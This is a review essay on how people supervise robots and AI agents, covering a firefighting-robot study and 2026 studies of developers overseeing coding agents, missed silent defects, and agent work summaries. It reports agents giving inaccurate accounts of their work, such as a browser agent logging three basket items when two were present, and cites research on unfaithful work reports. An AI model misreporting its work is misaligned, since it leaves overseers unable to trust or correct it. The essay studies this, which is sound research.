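Verhagen compared TEAMS with steering the robot by joystick. Four people without firefighting experience tried both in a small mock-up, with boxes for walls, waste bins for victims and a blurred camera image for smoke. With the joystick, they crashed more (a median of 3 times, against 0.5) but explored more of the rooms (88% against 38%) and found more of the victims (75% against 33%). Most found the joystick more frustrating and demanding, though, and they liked having destinations suggested to them.

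Another 26 non-experts only watched screen recordings of the two systems. They thought TEAMS would give the operator more workload than the joystick (50 against 39 out of 100) and less situation awareness, and they rated it much less usable. Their trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. Verhagen reports that they preferred the joystick, although the average he gives (+1.31) would favour TEAMS on the scale he describes. Their other ratings suggest that the plus sign is wrong.

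One firefighting expert watched the same recordings and disagreed with the non-experts. He thought TEAMS improved both workload and efficiency, and he approved of having the operator recognize victims, because computer vision struggles in smoke. He also wanted an option to take over manually, since three suggestions would not always be enough. He wanted rules that could change with the mission, because a crew might sometimes need to map the building before attending to victims.

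Verhagen concludes that videos are a poor way for non-experts to judge teamwork between people and robots. This is plausible, since steering looks easy when someone else does it well, and the expert knew from experience that it isn't. But the conclusion rests on comparing 26 viewers with four users and one expert. It is also unclear whether TEAMS is effective for finding people. The four users found fewer than half as many victims with it, and practice may or may not close that gap. Two of the four hardly used the chart of factors, so an explanation that is accurate and based on expert knowledge can still go unread. The system has not yet run on a fire brigade's own robot.

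### From watching to waiting

Software developers are now the professionals whose work with agents is easiest to study. A coding agent built on a large language model takes a request in ordinary language, plans the work, edits files, runs commands and returns a program. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use such agents on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervised the work. The researchers used the drawings to revise Sheridan's cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning.

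Developers still planned, but the plan also served as the first round of instruction, because the agent can act on a plan written in plain language. Learning changed more, because developers wrote down lessons from one job in files that the agent reads before the next. Some of what a supervisor would once have remembered is now in the agent's instructions.

The biggest change was to monitoring, which split into three activities. Developers sometimes watched the agent work, and sometimes left it running and did something else, which Park and colleagues call "waiting". One developer filled the time with "other work, or I just watch YouTube". When the agent had finished, they reviewed the result. The researchers also analysed online discussions among developers, some of whom described agents that ran for days without interruption. In the first 30 discussions they coded, 366 excerpts concerned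 reviewing and only 73 concerned monitoring. This suggests that the main work of supervision now comes after the agent has finished, although what people post about is only a rough guide to how they spend their time.

The developers had seen Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, which accounts for some of the resemblance. Their changes are more informative, because they had to depart from the model to make them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly found that developers' oversight begins when they configure the agent and plan the task, and continues through verification.

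This changes the out-of-the-loop problem. In the classic experiments, an operator who was supposed to be watching noticed a failure too late. A developer who returns to a finished program was not expected to watch, and has to reconstruct what happened from the result. Developers in the online discussions described keeping up their understanding of code they had not written as a separate demand, and some kept the difficult design decisions for themselves partly for this reason.

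The effect on workload also looks similar for current agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said the agents reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding. The developers wanted agents to be observable and reversible as well as reliable before giving them more autonomy.

### Missing errors with high confidence

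*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers, each completed six short tasks with an agent whose first answer the experimenters controlled. In two tasks the program was correct. In two it failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a "silent" defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

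Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but what they did often could not have exposed the defect. One program, for example, was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases. They recognised what it meant in 30 of these and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed the defect in two more cases by other means.

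How often people check an agent's work is therefore a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. Typing and mouse movement were no better as measures. Participants who fixed a defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading and thinking. Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were, at least when comparing tasks done by the same person.

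Skill at the task seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The first result is mildly encouraging for professionals, who know the work, but the second suggests that they will not get better at oversight just by delegating more.

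A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This fits the older finding that people watch automation less closely when it performs well. However, the second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

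The conditions made it too easy in one way to catch mistakes, because two thirds of the agent's first answers were wrong and participants were constantly reminded that it was fallible. If the automation conundrum applies, a developer whose agent makes a silent mistake once in fifty tasks should miss a larger share of them. But a developer also has more at stake than a volunteer does. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

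### Learning from failures that nobody sees

In most of the experiments on trust calibration, participants learned after each piece of advice from RescueBot or the Recommender whether it had been right. Developers often lack this feedback, because a silent defect may not be discovered for months, if ever.

This distorts what an operator learns from experience. Suppose an agent makes a silent mistake in 10 tasks out of 100, and its operator catches them at the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, 28 out of 71. The operator will count about four mistakes and conclude that the agent is right 96% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. Their trust will be too high even though it matches the evidence they have.

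Telling people about the mistakes they missed seems to help. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three programs had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this and 18 of 35 afterwards, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so as with the Army aviators, their behavior changed more than their self-reports.

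New versions of an agent make learning from experience harder still. A scripted agent behaves the same way throughout an experiment, whereas a developer may get a new model before having properly learned the weaknesses of the old one. Suppose the old version failed one task in ten. An unchanged agent would complete n tasks in a row without failing with probability

0.9ⁿ,

which first drops below 5% at n = 29. The operator therefore needs 29 straight successes before they have reasonable evidence that the new version is better. If they notice only 28 failures in 71, they need about 75. Even then they would know only the average, and a new version may be better at one kind of task and worse at another. In Lee and See's terms, the operator needs high temporal specificity, but has little evidence on which to base it.

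### Explanations that may not match the work

A developer who comes back to a finished job learns much of what happened from the agent's own account. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of how well people can use such accounts. The agent in these studies, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its steps with explanations, summaries and screenshots.

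In the first study, participants worked with the agent on everyday tasks and often got them wrong. In ten of twelve attempts, they miscalculated how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In a pizza order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then tested different summaries of the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying the agent's approach was reasonable. In the last study, a new display showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right.

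Twelve people is too small a sample to tell whether the small gain in accuracy was due to chance or reflects a useful improvement. But the pattern resembles the Recommender experiments, where transparency sped up decisions and did little to help people reject wrong advice. It also supports the worry that a plausible account can reassure people without making them better at judging the result.

Another problem is that a language model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, according to earlier work cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. The older experiments did not have this problem. The Recommender's bar graphs showed the sums it had actually done, and TEAMS also gives its reasons accurately.

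Statements about what the agent did are easier to verify, because there is usually a record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) checks coding agents' reports of their work against such records. It treats how accurate developers think the reports are as a separate question, so it does not show how often inaccurate reports mislead them. It does mention an earlier study in which a participant relied on a code comment that described behaviour the code did not have.

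Ignoring the explanation and judging only the result doesn't solve the problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people could give a coding agent feedback only on its visible output. None of the full tasks succeeded, because many different faults inside a program can produce the same wrong result. This finding is close to Johnson and Bradshaw's argument that trust based only on results is brittle. The survey adds that a record of approvals doesn't show whether anyone checked the work, since careful and careless approvals look the same.

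### Is anyone teaming with these agents?

These studies retest the older findings on supervision fairly directly. People lose track of work they don't do themselves, relax after a run of successes, and read a clearer display faster without catching many more errors. The samples are small, and in the most controlled experiment the researchers had planted the defects, but the results are consistent with the laboratory work.

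The findings on interdependence have been tested less. Neither Dissanayake and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied how much the person and the agent depended on each other, or compared trust ratings with the agent's reliability. Most of the work that Park and colleagues observed was also sequential, with the developer planning, the agent building and the developer reviewing. Planning is the exception, because some developers have the agent interview them about missing details or criticise a draft plan, and the plan goes back and forth until both have contributed to it.

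Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and others in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust, even though planning together is where one might expect close interaction to improve calibration. They also cite tests in a system called Collaborative Gym, where people and agents working together performed better than agents alone, but communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users. These findings offer some evidence that teaming improves results, but none that it teaches people how far to trust the agent.
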